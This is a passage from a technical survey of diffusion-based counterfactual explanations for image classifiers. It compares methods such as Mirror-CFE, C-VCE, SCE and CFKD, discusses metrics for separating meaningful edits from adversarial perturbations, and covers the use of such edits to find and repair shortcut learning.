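Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that SCE's locking works only for features in different parts of the image. They extend DiDAE, which edits an image's CLIP vector, to test named directions separately. Their method moves the vector along one of 6,144 directions from a public dictionary, as far as the data support, and decodes the result. It counts an edit only if the actual classifier changes its prediction and the intended component has demonstrably moved. It then ranks the directions by how many counted edits each produces.

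They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars. The direction in the dictionary with the highest activations was "trains", which doesn't show how the classifier separates the two. Using their ranking, they instead found a direction named "tracks", with 40 verified flips, and another for graffiti, a cue that earlier research had linked to freight cars.

The decoded images also showed that some of the dictionary's names were inaccurate. The "tracks" direction represented a central view along a receding track, not rails anywhere in a picture. So a single step in the vector can still change several visible things at once, including the viewpoint and the layout. Testing directions separately removes correlations that come from following the classifier's gradient across many components, but a decoder trained on real photographs still determines what each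 step looks like.

### Mirror-CFE and the classifier's own features

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object to using any external generator. They argue that edits from a separate encoder and generator do not correspond to the classifier's decision boundaries, and that an external encoder can introduce its own bias. Their method, Mirror-CFE, chooses the counterfactual in the classifier's own feature space and then turns it into an image.

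Let $z_s$ be the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. That layer is linear, so the boundary between the original class and the target class is flat. If $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, Mirror-CFE moves the features straight across the boundary:

$$z_k=z_s-2k\,\frac{w^\top z_s+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k=0.5$ the features lie on the boundary, and at $k=1$ they reach the mirror image of $z_s$, where the classifier's confidences in the two classes are swapped. (The published formula divides by $\lVert w\rVert$ instead of $\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is correct only if $\lVert w\rVert=1$.) Increasing $k$ gradually gives an animation from one class to the other. The change to the features depends only on the classifier, since no generative model has been used yet.

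A viewer can't read a feature vector, so Mirror-CFE trains a decoder to turn it into an image. The training rewards images that produce the intended confidences and features in the classifier and that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. Extra connections pass detail from the original image to the decoder, and a heatmap from the classifier limits where the decoder can make changes.

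This decoder needs its own prior. In the correlated example, the classifier's features contain only $x_1$, so $z_k$ doesn't specify $x_2$. If the decoder copies $-0.8$ from the original, the edit correctly changes only $x_1$, but the combination is unlikely and the second network may reject it. If the decoder draws 0.8, the image is more realistic, but the edit again misleadingly changes $x_2$. Mirror-CFE's heatmap and extra connections push the decoder towards copying, while its realism loss pushes it towards the likelier combination. The balance between these effects depends on the training, not on the classifier's decision boundary.

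Chowdhury and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, clothing and blood cells, the classifier's confidence in the decoded image differed from the intended confidence by less than 3 percentage points on average. Because training minimises a closely related quantity, this shows that the decoder learned its task, but not that the visible change is the reason for the classifier's answer.

The method also produced adversarial patterns. With an ordinary closeness penalty, the decoder learned to add imperceptible noise to the original image. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that compares distances between images with distances between features. Even then, they judged the earliest flips to be adversarial in two of their three clothing examples and in the blood-cell example. Larger values of $k$ gave more visible changes.

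Mirror-CFE therefore has a limited advantage. It uses the classifier to determine where the counterfactual should lie, and it sets in advance the confidence the image should receive. Its published ablations vary the losses and the connections between the networks. A further test, retraining the decoder for a classifier with random weights, would show how many of the visible changes come from the decoder alone.

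### C-VCE and the model it explains

Making the classifier and generator the same model also avoids a mismatch between them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* presents C-VCE, which inserts a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into the middle of a latent diffusion model. The first half of the network estimates each concept from the noisy code, and the second half uses these estimates to predict the noise. To make a counterfactual, the user changes one estimate, for instance "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model denoises with the new value.

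C-VCE also uses a classifier's gradient to compute a mask $M$ at each step. Inside the mask it follows the new concepts, and outside it returns to the original code $\hat x$:

$$\hat\epsilon=M\odot\epsilon_{\text{new}}+(1-M)\odot\epsilon_{\text{back}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the noise prediction for the altered list of concepts, computed with classifier-free guidance, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The term $\epsilon_{\text{back}}$ is the noise that separates the current code from the original one, so removing it leads back to $\hat x$.

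If the mask comes from an external classifier, that classifier influences where the edit appears, but the diffusion model determines what appears there. The edit therefore shows what the diffusion model has learned to draw for "smiling". It explains C-VCE's own concept layer, and would be useful if someone deployed C-VCE as the classifier. It can't show why a separate classifier made its decision, even if that classifier labels the result "smiling". On CelebA, an external classifier did so for 97.9 per cent of C-VCE's edits.

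An experiment in adding beards to women shows the difference. C-VCE changed the external classifier's answer in only 1.27 per cent of cases, while a latent version of DVCE, which follows a classifier's gradient, changed it in 74.83 per cent, often with visible artefacts. Few if any women in CelebA have beards, and C-VCE suppressed the combination. The paper presents this as respect for the data distribution and states that C-VCE's edits follow the biases and correlations of the training data.

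C-VCE's failure to flip the answer may be the right result for a question about plausible faces, but it doesn't show how the external classifier would respond to a beard on a woman's face. The latent DVCE edits suggest that the classifier can detect one. The same paper reports that changing a face to "male" removed make-up but kept long hair, because make-up is more strongly correlated with gender in CelebA. A viewer might mistake the missing make-up for evidence about a classifier that had no part in removing it.

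### Why some prior is unavoidable

Removing the diffusion model would remove its correlations, but could also make the edits less useful for explaining the classifier. On the Square images, Bender and colleagues ran SCE without the diffusion filter and found that its edits changed the dominant feature at only 55.1 per cent of the true rate, compared with 103.9 per cent with the filter. Using the edits to correct the classifier's training eliminated 93.4 per cent of its errors on test images without the planted correlation when SCE included the filter, but only 32.8 per cent when it did not. In this experiment, the prior helped to reveal the classifier's reasons.

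A stronger prior isn't always better. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that correctly shows which features the classifier used is more valuable than a good one that doesn't. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series, warns that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while making that measurement less meaningful. Its generator's uncertainty estimates were poor on the groups of data where its explanations scored best. The result may not transfer to images, but it is a reason to test the generator separately instead of judging it by its explanations.

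Choosing a different prior is often useful. If the generator's training data were rebalanced so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, the most plausible edit from $(-1,-0.8)$ that kept as much of the original as possible would be $(1,-0.8)$. The edit would stay readable without suggesting that $x_2$ mattered. For faces, this would mean training on as many smiling people without lipstick as with it. Rebalancing requires knowing which features to separate and having enough examples of each combination, which are hard to find for bearded women.

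## How can a meaningful edit be told from a disguised attack?

Most papers evaluate counterfactual edits by their flip rate, distance from the original and FID, but ordinary adversarial examples do almost perfectly on all three. Suppose an attack changes the decision of the classifier being explained by shifting every value in a 256-by-256 colour image by one brightness level out of 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacked image's $\ell_1$ distance from the original is about 771 and its $\ell_2$ distance is 1.7, compared with 12,799 and 48 for the average DVCE edit in the ImageNet comparison by Augustin and colleagues. A set of such attacks would have a flip rate of 100 per cent and probably an FID near zero, because the images are almost identical to the originals.

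### Comparing edits with other photographs

In the ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues compute the split FID (sFID) by splitting a dataset in two, editing one half, and measuring the FID between these edits and the untouched half. They average the results over ten splits. Using sFID instead of FID can reverse a ranking. For age edits on the larger CelebA-HQ faces, ACE with the $\ell_2$ distance has a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7), but DiME has a slightly better sFID (27.8 against 28.2).

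sFID compares edited images from one random half of a collection with the originals in the other half. This removes the advantage of comparing edits with their own originals, but an invisible attack still does well. The two halves differ only by chance, so even unedited photographs would have an excellent sFID. The other half also contains both smiling and unsmiling faces, so an image can fit in without changing class.

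DVCE's cross-over evaluation penalises an invisible attack because it compares the edits with real photographs from the target classes. Augustin and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to choose related target classes, and they matched the class proportions in the photographs. An invisible attack would score about 41.5, as unedited images do, while DVCE scores 17.6.

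This score is still an average over thousands of images, so it can hide a large minority of failures. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in the original class and 2 in the target class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The FID for one feature is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so unedited images score 4. If half the edits become typical members of the target class and the other half don't change, the score falls to about 1.2. The evaluation also can't show what the classifier contributed, because an image editor that drew the target class without using the classifier could do very well.

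### Changed pixels and changed attributes

COUT, a measure by Khorram and Fuxin, swaps in the most changed pixels first and rewards an edit that moves the explained classifier toward the target class early. A faint pattern of equal strength everywhere tends to score badly if it only just crosses the decision boundary. With a linear classifier, for example, the classifier's score would move on average in proportion to the number of pixels replaced, and the answer would flip only at the end. A one-pixel attack would flip the answer at the first replacement, so it would score well. COUT can therefore separate concentrated changes from diffuse ones, but it doesn't measure whether a change is meaningful.

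For face images, researchers also report the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC). A second network predicts CelebA's 40 attributes for the original and edited images, and MNAC is the average number of predictions that differ. A lower MNAC is usually considered better, but an attack that leaves this network's predictions unchanged would get the best possible score, zero.

In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues object to MNAC for a different reason. If a classifier relies on several correlated attributes, a method that reveals all of them will change more attributes than one that edits only the main feature, and so will score worse. They propose Correlation Difference instead. Let $O_a(x)$ be the second network's yes-or-no answer for attribute $a$, and $M_q(x)$ the edit of $x$ that targets attribute $q$. The change in $a$ is

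$$\delta_a(x)=O_a\bigl(M_q(x)\bigr)-O_a(x)$$

Over all successful edits, $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$. The measure compares it with $c_{qa}$, the correlation between the two labels in the dataset:

$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_a\bigl|c_{qa}-c^M_{qa}\bigr|$$

Lower scores are better. On smiles, DiME (2.30) and DiVE (2.36) are nearly equal, although DiME looked clearly better on MNAC (3.72 against 4.63).

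Correlation Difference favours edits in which attributes change together as often as they occur together in the data, whether or not the classifier uses them, so it doesn't penalise every unintended change. Suppose smiling and lipstick have a correlation of 0.5 and the classifier ignores lipstick. Changing only the smile gives a correlation of zero between the two changes, which adds 0.5 to a method's score, while a method that also adds and removes lipstick just often enough to match the data adds nothing, even though it misleads the viewer.

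An ablation in the ACE paper supports this objection. Passing the attacked faces through the diffusion model again, without guidance from the classifier, lowered the Correlation Difference from 3.05 to 1.68, while MNAC stayed almost the same (3.48 and 3.43). Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. If so, the diffusion model's learned prior can improve the Correlation Difference by itself.

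### A similarity score with two directions

Researchers disagree on whether higher or lower values are better for some measures. One is $S^3$, short for SimSiam Similarity. It encodes the original and the edit with a network that learned image features without labels, then takes the cosine similarity of the two encodings. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced it in the ACE paper to measure closeness for images other than faces, so they count higher values as better. They checked it against a similarity score from a face-recognition network. Both measures ranked four kinds of image pair in the same order, but both put the unrefined attack first. For smiles, the attack's $S^3$ was 0.993, compared with 0.988 for the finished ACE edit, 0.940 for DiME and 0.434 for random pairs of faces.

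*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2024 version) treats lower $S^3$ values as better. It argues that SimSiam's features respond to semantic content, so a lower similarity means the edit made more semantic changes. It also cites a rank correlation of −0.83 between $S^3$ and the flip rate.

That correlation comes from 12 results, for two versions each of ACE and LDCE on three pairs of ImageNet classes. The six ACE results alone give about −0.94, so the correlation isn't only due to a difference between the two methods. It doesn't hold on the BDD-OIA driving scenes in the ACE paper, where ACE with the $\ell_1$ distance has both a higher $S^3$ than DiME (0.998 against 0.934) and a higher flip rate (99.9 against 91.7 per cent). Even a consistent correlation with the flip rate would be weak support, because attacks also flip the classifier's prediction.

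Whether a higher or lower $S^3$ counts as better affects which method wins. On zebras and sorrels, the published average rank over five measures is 1.8 for LDCE-cls and 2.1 for ACE with the $\ell_2$ distance. Reversing the direction of $S^3$ changes these to 2.0 and 1.9, which puts ACE first. Neither direction makes sense without a limit, since an untouched photograph has the highest possible similarity and a photograph of something else may have a very low one. It would be better to report $S^3$ as a description of how much changed and leave it out of the ranking.

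### What people see in the edits

Human judgement is the most direct test for an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate 44 edits. All were researchers in machine learning or related areas, but none worked on visual counterfactuals. They saw each original with the results of three methods in random order, and could select any number of images that showed meaningful features of the target class, looked realistic, or showed subtle but understandable changes.

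| Judgement | DVCE (%) | SVCE (%) | Blended Diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features of the target class | 62.0 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Realistic | 34.7 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
| Subtle but understandable change | 45.0 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

Blended Diffusion scores highest on realism partly because some of its edits barely changed the photograph. When the task was to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, 80 per cent of participants found its image realistic but only 20 per cent saw meaningful features. Augustin and colleagues note that the method had left the original unchanged. Realism ratings, like FID, can therefore favour a method that changes too little, and this failure showed up only in the answers about meaningful features.

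The study used only a robust classifier, so it didn't test the cone projection or show whether DVCE avoids producing disguised attacks when it explains ordinary classifiers. The participants also knew the target class, which may have helped them see its features. In a stricter study, participants would see only the edited image and say what it depicts.

Even that answer wouldn't show whether the visible change or a hidden pattern changed the classifier's decision. Researchers could test whether an explanation improves people's understanding by measuring how well they predict the classifier's answers to new photographs before and after seeing the explanation's edits. Augustin and colleagues asked only about how the edits looked.

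### Agreement between classifiers

Human labels are expensive, so Väth and colleagues estimated the true class of each edit with a committee of other networks trained on the same data. They made 92,400 edits with DVCE-style guidance, covering seven classifiers and four versions of the method. For edits towards closely related classes, the table below gives the flip rate and the range of target-class rates among the other trained networks in the committee. The figures without the robust helper again come from the published changes.

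| Explained classifier | Flip rate, with helper (%) | Other networks, with helper (%) | Flip rate, no helper (%) | Other networks, no helper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 84 | 65–76 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 98 | 3–10 |
| Noise-trained U-Net | 99 | 36–57 | 95 | 5–30 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |
| Swin transformer | 90 | 30–64 | 71 | 1–28 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 7–20 | 57 | 1–3 |

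For AlexNet, removing the helper hardly affects the flip rate, but agreement among the other networks almost disappears. Väth and colleagues conclude that the edits made without the helper are mostly adversarial, as are many of those made with it. The pattern was similar when the target class was unrelated to the original, such as pizza for a cheetah. AlexNet's flip rate fell by only 3 points, while the other networks' agreement fell by 14 to 22 points.

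Some disagreement is normal, since these networks also misclassify real photographs. AlexNet, for example, is 63.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet. These errors can't explain why agreement drops so sharply without the helper, because the committee is the same in both cases.

Väth and colleagues argue that low agreement should reduce a user's trust in the classifier, not necessarily in the method. If an edit changes the classifier's answer but not the object's class, the classifier is relying on a feature it shouldn't. That is fair, but unless the edit also makes that feature visible, the user learns only that the classifier is fragile.

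Classifiers can agree on an edit that is still an attack. Adversarial patterns often transfer to other classifiers, especially if the attack goes well past the decision boundary. For example, an attack that moves the input from $(-2,0)$ to $(-1.97,\,0.25)$ changes the answers of both $f=x_1+10x_2$ and $g=x_1+8x_2$. The sound classifier $x_1$ would reject this edit because $x_1$ is still clearly negative. A committee therefore needs members with different weaknesses. ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer accept relatively many of each other's edits without the helper, but they may share flaws as well as meaningful features.

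The committee can also make the opposite error, treating a meaningful edit as an attack, when one classifier relies on a cue that the others don't use. Suppose a classifier has learned that a copyright tag means "smiling", and an edit adds a clearly visible tag. The other classifiers' answers should not change, so the committee would count the edit as an attack. Yet the edit correctly shows an engineer what is wrong with the first classifier, which an edit that changed every classifier's answer would not have revealed.

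### A copy of the explained classifier

The test by Bender and colleagues partly avoids this problem because their second network is a copy of the explained classifier. If the original responds to a copyright tag and the training images include tags, the copy should learn the same response. But the copy can also learn the same faint patterns in the data, so some invisible changes can still pass the test.

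Bender and colleagues start from three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out for expert systems in 1993. An explanation should match what the system does (fidelity), a person should be able to follow it (understandability), and it should contain enough information to be useful (sufficiency). For counterfactuals, Bender and colleagues interpret fidelity as robust flips that follow the classifier's main variations, understandability as few changed features, and sufficiency as several different edits for each image.

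Their method, SCE, tries to meet all three. It first trains a surrogate network that imitates the explained classifier but responds more smoothly. The training includes adversarial images, blends of pairs of images and softened labels. SCE then repeats these steps:

1. It follows the surrogate's gradient through a diffusion model.
2. It blocks changes that an earlier edit of the same image has already used.
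3. It restores the parts of the image that have changed little.
4. It stops if the explained classifier itself has changed its answer.

The smoothing addresses errors among realistic images by making the search follow broad trends in the classifier's score instead of narrow bumps. On the artificial Square images, removing the smoothing reduced the flip rate from 100 to 2 per cent. But smoothing may also make SCE miss a narrow sensitivity that the explained classifier really has.

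Bender and colleagues write that on five of six tasks, SCE has the largest share of flips that carry over to the copy, but their table shows it first on four. ACE leads on plain smiles and on Square, where it flipped only 3.4 per cent of the images. Multiplying this share by the flip rate gives a more informative measure, the share of all attempts that changed both networks' answers. The table below lists it in per cent, followed by a measure called gain where they report one.

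| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 39.2 | 89.0 |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 19.0 / 37.8 | 11.0 / 3.0 | 8.5 / 8.3 | 94.0 / 69.6 |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 32.2 / 16.0 | 14.0 / −0.4 | 8.0 / 0.2 | 42.5 / 30.9 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 9.3 | 8.8 / −3.3 | 96.1 / 93.4 |
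| Tissue samples, ResNet-18 | 16.5 / 7.0 | 41.5 / −3.8 | 46.5 / 16.3 | 53.0 / 22.0 |

SCE ranks last on plain smiles and first on the other five tasks, though its lead on tissue samples is narrow. The test may also favour SCE, because SCE searches for edits with one imitation of the explained classifier and the test scores them with another. SCE's edits have therefore already had to work on both the classifier and an imitation of it before they are tested on a third network.

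Gain measures whether the edits help to repair a classifier that relies on a misleading cue. A simulated user, who knows the correct answers, receives the edits and proposes corrected training data. After retraining, the classifier takes a test without the misleading correlation:

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

A gain of 100 per cent would mean that retraining removed every error, and a negative gain means that it made the classifier worse. This measure is useful because an edit that carries over to a copy can still fail to reveal the main reason for the classifier's decisions. On tissue samples, DiME's edits changed both networks' predictions in 41.5 per cent of attempts, yet retraining with them slightly increased the errors. The edits changed the dominant feature at only 2.1 per cent of its true rate.

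Bender and colleagues describe this procedure as a reproducible simulation of a human study that doesn't depend on subjective feedback. But the simulated user already knows what is correct, while a real viewer has to recognise the change in the picture and work out what it means. A high gain therefore shows that the edits contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a person would find it.

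Their scores for sparsity and diversity are less helpful for detecting attacks. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in an image's attributes or other known factors, then

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|},\qquad \text{Diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$$

where the average leaves out the largest change, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ come from two edits of the same image. Making every change a thousand times smaller affects neither score, so an edit that nobody can see may count as both sparse and diverse.

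### Fresh noise and another denoising

Another test adds new noise to the finished edit, denoises it without guidance and runs the classifier being explained again. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values should often disappear, while an edit such as a broad smile should remain.

For $f=x_1+10x_2$ and the thin cloud of data from the discussion of ACE, the realistic attack at $(-0.75,\,0.08)$ has a score just above zero. With noise of 0.34, an ideal denoiser moves it on average to about $(-0.67,\,0.006)$, where the score is about $-0.61$. A genuine edit at $(0.5,0)$ moves to about $(0.45,0)$, and its score stays positive. The second pass exposes the attack here because the first search left $x_2$ only just large enough to flip the answer.

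With a longer search, enough of $x_2$ could survive the second pass as well. Survival is therefore weak evidence that an edit is meaningful if the method optimised its edits through the same denoiser, as ACE does. When Jeanneret and colleagues changed only ACE's denoising schedule, about one edit in fifteen stopped working.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the denoiser may remove faint but meaningful changes, such as a fine skin texture that indicates age. Noise alone also changes some of the classifier's answers, as happened in DiME's unguided run. A fair test would compare the edits with known attacks and with real photographs that the classifier scores with similar confidence, all at the same noise level. If the edits survive about as often as the photographs and much more often than the attacks, they probably don't depend on a fragile pattern.

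### Making the change in the physical world

The most independent check is to make the change to a real person or object and photograph it, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with a frown for ACE. The diffusion model doesn't generate the new photograph, so it can't have added a hidden pattern or a correlated feature. The camera, the light and the person's pose also vary a little, so the result is unlikely to depend on exact pixel values.

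A physical test must reproduce the change itself rather than print the edited image, because adversarial examples can still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed. The physical change may also bring others with it. A person who frowns might lower their head or narrow their eyes, so linking the classifier's answer to the frown requires several photographs of several people.

A successful test with a real photograph shows that the named feature can change the classifier's prediction in real conditions. It doesn't show that this feature caused the change in the original edit, which may have contained a hidden pattern as well. It also doesn't show that the feature is a good reason for the prediction. For example, a frown may lead a classifier to predict an older age, although frowning doesn't make a person older.

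Many edits, such as turning a horse into a zebra, are physically impossible. In those cases, researchers can look for existing photographs that differ in the suspected feature, as Schrodi and colleagues did with LDCE. Those photographs will also differ in other ways, so the comparison needs many of them, including similar ones without the feature.

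## Which classifier faults have these methods found, and which do they miss?

Several classifier faults that counterfactual edits first suggested also appear in unedited photographs. The checks on these photographs differ in how many people or images they cover and in how well they isolate the suspected cause.

### Frowns and cheekbones

Jeanneret and colleagues examined ACE's edits for a CelebA-HQ classifier that predicts age and smiling. Many edits from "young" to "old" suggested that a frown could change the prediction. They photographed one person in the same scene, without and then with a frown, and the prediction changed from "young" to "old".

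An example from one person shows that the classifier can make this mistake, but not how often it does. If that person's score was already close to the decision boundary, a slight turn of the head might also have changed the prediction.

The edits towards "smiling" suggested that the classifier associated smiling with high cheekbones and red cheeks. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence further. Jeanneret and colleagues don't say how many people they tested. The make-up test is better evidence because it compares the same face with and without make-up, whereas people with high and low cheekbones differ in many other ways. "High cheekbones" is one of CelebA's 40 labels, so it would be easy to measure the classifier's error rate on thousands of unsmiling faces with and without them.

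Other suggested faults have not been checked this way. ACE's edits of driving scenes put traffic-light colours on buildings, but Jeanneret and colleagues didn't test whether coloured lights on a real building affect the classifier. The paper that introduced SCE, by Bender and colleagues, shows two edits that make their classifier rate a face as less smiling. One covers the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlines the face in black without touching the mouth. Both would be easy to try on a real face.

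### Three errors of an ImageNet classifier

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* starts from photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and edits them towards the correct class. The edits should add the features the classifier needed to recognise that class. A young bald eagle gained a white head, which these birds develop only as adults. Other edits suggested that the classifier mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

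The edits alone are weak evidence, because LDCE's prompt names the correct class, and the prompt alone could have produced the white head. Schrodi and colleagues therefore looked for more examples of each error. They first tried InstructPix2Pix, a text-driven image editor, but it often failed to follow the instructions, so they collected 50 images from the internet for each error.

| Images | Error rate on the 50 images (%) | Reduction in test errors after fine-tuning (%) |
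|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagles | 88 | 40 |
| Painted wooden spoons | 74 | 32 |
| Closed-toe sandals | 48 | 16 |

For the last column, they added half of each set to the ImageNet training images, retrained only the network's final layer, and tested the network on the other half. The reductions are probably in percentage points, because all three are multiples of 4 and one image in 25 is 4 per cent. That would mean 10, 8 and 4 fewer errors.

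The error rates confirm that these mistakes recur, but they don't isolate the cause. For instance, young bald eagles also have browner tails and darker beaks than adults, and the paper gives no error rate for adult eagles found in the same way. The successful fine-tuning doesn't prove the diagnosis either, because training on 25 more young eagles would probably help no matter which feature had misled the classifier. The edits were still useful, because the researchers learned from them which images to collect.

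### Retraining on false counterfactuals

A repair method can also use the edits themselves as training images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do this to correct classifiers that rely on misleading cues. They call these "Clever Hans" classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), repeats four steps:

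1. SCE edits each training image to change the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, either a person or a program, compares the edit with the original and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edit is a false counterfactual, and it joins the training set with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

CelebA contains few blond men, so a hair-colour classifier can learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair. When SCE edits an image of a blond woman towards "not blond", the result is sometimes a blond man. Because the hair is still blond, the teacher labels the image "blond", which adds another blond man to the training set.

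The paper is inconsistent about how to handle true counterfactuals, in which the defining feature really has changed. Its text describes adding them to the training set with the target label, but its pseudocode adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, discard the true ones because they usually resemble images that are already common in the training set.

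Most of the experiments use 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between the cue and the class. If this is an ordinary correlation between two evenly split features, the cue doesn't match the class in only about 20 images, 10 in each class. If each of the other 980 yields one false counterfactual in which only the cue has changed, the cue will match the class in 980 images and not match it in about 1,000, so the correlation almost disappears. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from every group, could use at most about 40 of the original images.

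Bender and colleagues measure success by average group accuracy. They split the test images into four groups, each class with and without the cue, and average the four accuracies. A classifier that follows only the cue gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50 per cent.

| Task | Original classifier | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | DFR | GroupDRO | DiffAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
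| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Smiling with tag | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 63.1 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Tissue samples | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 65.9 |

DiffAug adds image variations generated by the same diffusion model, but without guidance from the classifier. It has no effect on three of the five tasks, so extra generated images alone don't explain CFKD's gains. GroupDRO gives the most training weight to the group with the largest errors, and the two ClArC methods make the classifier less sensitive to the direction in its features that represents the cue.

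The researchers planted the shortcuts in the Square and tag images. For the blond-hair and tissue tasks, they strengthened existing correlations by choosing which images to include. The follicle task is the most natural. Its 1,507 microscope images come from a test of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring. The classifier has to separate "primordial" from "growing" follicles by the cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. A rule based on size alone would be right on 82 per cent of the images but have an average group accuracy of only 50 per cent. CFKD raises the classifier's average group accuracy from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent.

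CFKD leads on four tasks. Bender and colleagues describe the margin as wide, but on blond hair CFKD beats DFR by only 1.6 points. They also say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the baselines received perfect group labels. But in most experiments CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and a real user would rarely have that information either.

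The method works even when the correlation holds in every training image, because it can generate images that break it. DFR and RR-ClArC can't run in that case.

CFKD's gains are smaller for stronger networks. On the tissue samples, it adds 23.4 points to a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, it adds 2.7 points when the whole network is fine-tuned and 4.6 when only a linear layer on top is trained.

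Human teachers gave feedback only on the Square images, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. One round of their feedback improved the classifier, but less than the oracle's did. A teacher who accepted and rejected edits at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, so the method needs correct labels.

A teacher can label an edit correctly without noticing what has changed. If an edit adds only a faint pattern to an unsmiling face, the teacher still labels the face unsmiling, and retraining on that label is a form of adversarial training. An improved classifier therefore doesn't prove that anyone has understood its fault. The published examples are better evidence of that understanding, because the edits visibly change different features before and after retraining. They shift from the background to the square, from the copyright tag to the facial expression, from make-up to hair colour,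 and from the size of the follicle to the cells around the egg.

The repair also depends heavily on which method makes the edits:

| Task | Before retraining | With SCE's edits | With FastDiME's edits | With DiME's edits | With ACE's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 88.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Smiling with tag | 51.4 | 79.6 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Tissue samples | 55.3 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 55.3 |

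ACE matches SCE on the tag but doesn't help on the other two tasks. FastDiME's success on Square is surprising, because in the paper that introduced SCE, retraining with FastDiME's edits slightly increased the errors on Square. The two studies share several authors and use similar set-ups, so their disagreement may mean that each method's results vary a good deal between runs.

A later paper, *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), extends the approach by proposing false counterfactuals for datasets with rare classes and an unknown number of misleading cues. Delzer and Bender compare CFKD with GroupDRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods when data are scarce and the correlation is very strong, and find CFKD the most consistently effective. Both also worked on the 2025 CFKD study, so this isn't an independent replication.

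They also report a practical problem for all the methods. If the validation images contain the same correlation as the training images, very few of them break it, so researchers can't reliably choose settings or tell which version of the classifier is best. CFKD makes these choices using "feedback accuracy", the share of new edits that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. But a classifier could score well on this measure and still rely on a cue that the edits never change.

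### Cues that are not objects

Classifiers can respond to a cue with a clear location and outline, such as a copyright tag, but also to a colour cast over the whole image, a surface texture, fine camera sensor noise or compression traces. Three parts of the usual methods work against edits that would reveal these other cues.

Jeanneret and colleagues want ACE's filter to remove very fine, high-frequency patterns because ordinary attacks use them. In photographs, the variance of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its spatial frequency, so a pattern ten times as fine has about a hundredth of the variance. If the coarse pattern has a variance of 1, an ideal denoiser at ACE's noise level keeps 90 per cent of it but only 8 per cent of the fine one, as with the coordinates of the thin Gaussian cloud. The denoiser removes the same share of the fine pattern whether it is an attack or a compression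 trace that the classifier learned from its training images.

These methods show texture more easily when it is strong and common in the diffusion model's training images. ACE, for example, can add stripes, spots and fluffy fur. Schrodi and colleagues observe that LDCE edits coarse shapes first and adds textures in the later steps, when little noise remains. RCSB weakens the classifier's influence in those steps to prevent adversarial attacks, so it is probably also less able to show fine texture.

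**Sparse distances.** Two edits could flip the same classifier's prediction, one by changing 1 per cent of the pixels by half the brightness range and the other by shifting every pixel by 2 per cent of the range.

| Edit | Mean absolute change | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Cast over the whole image | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

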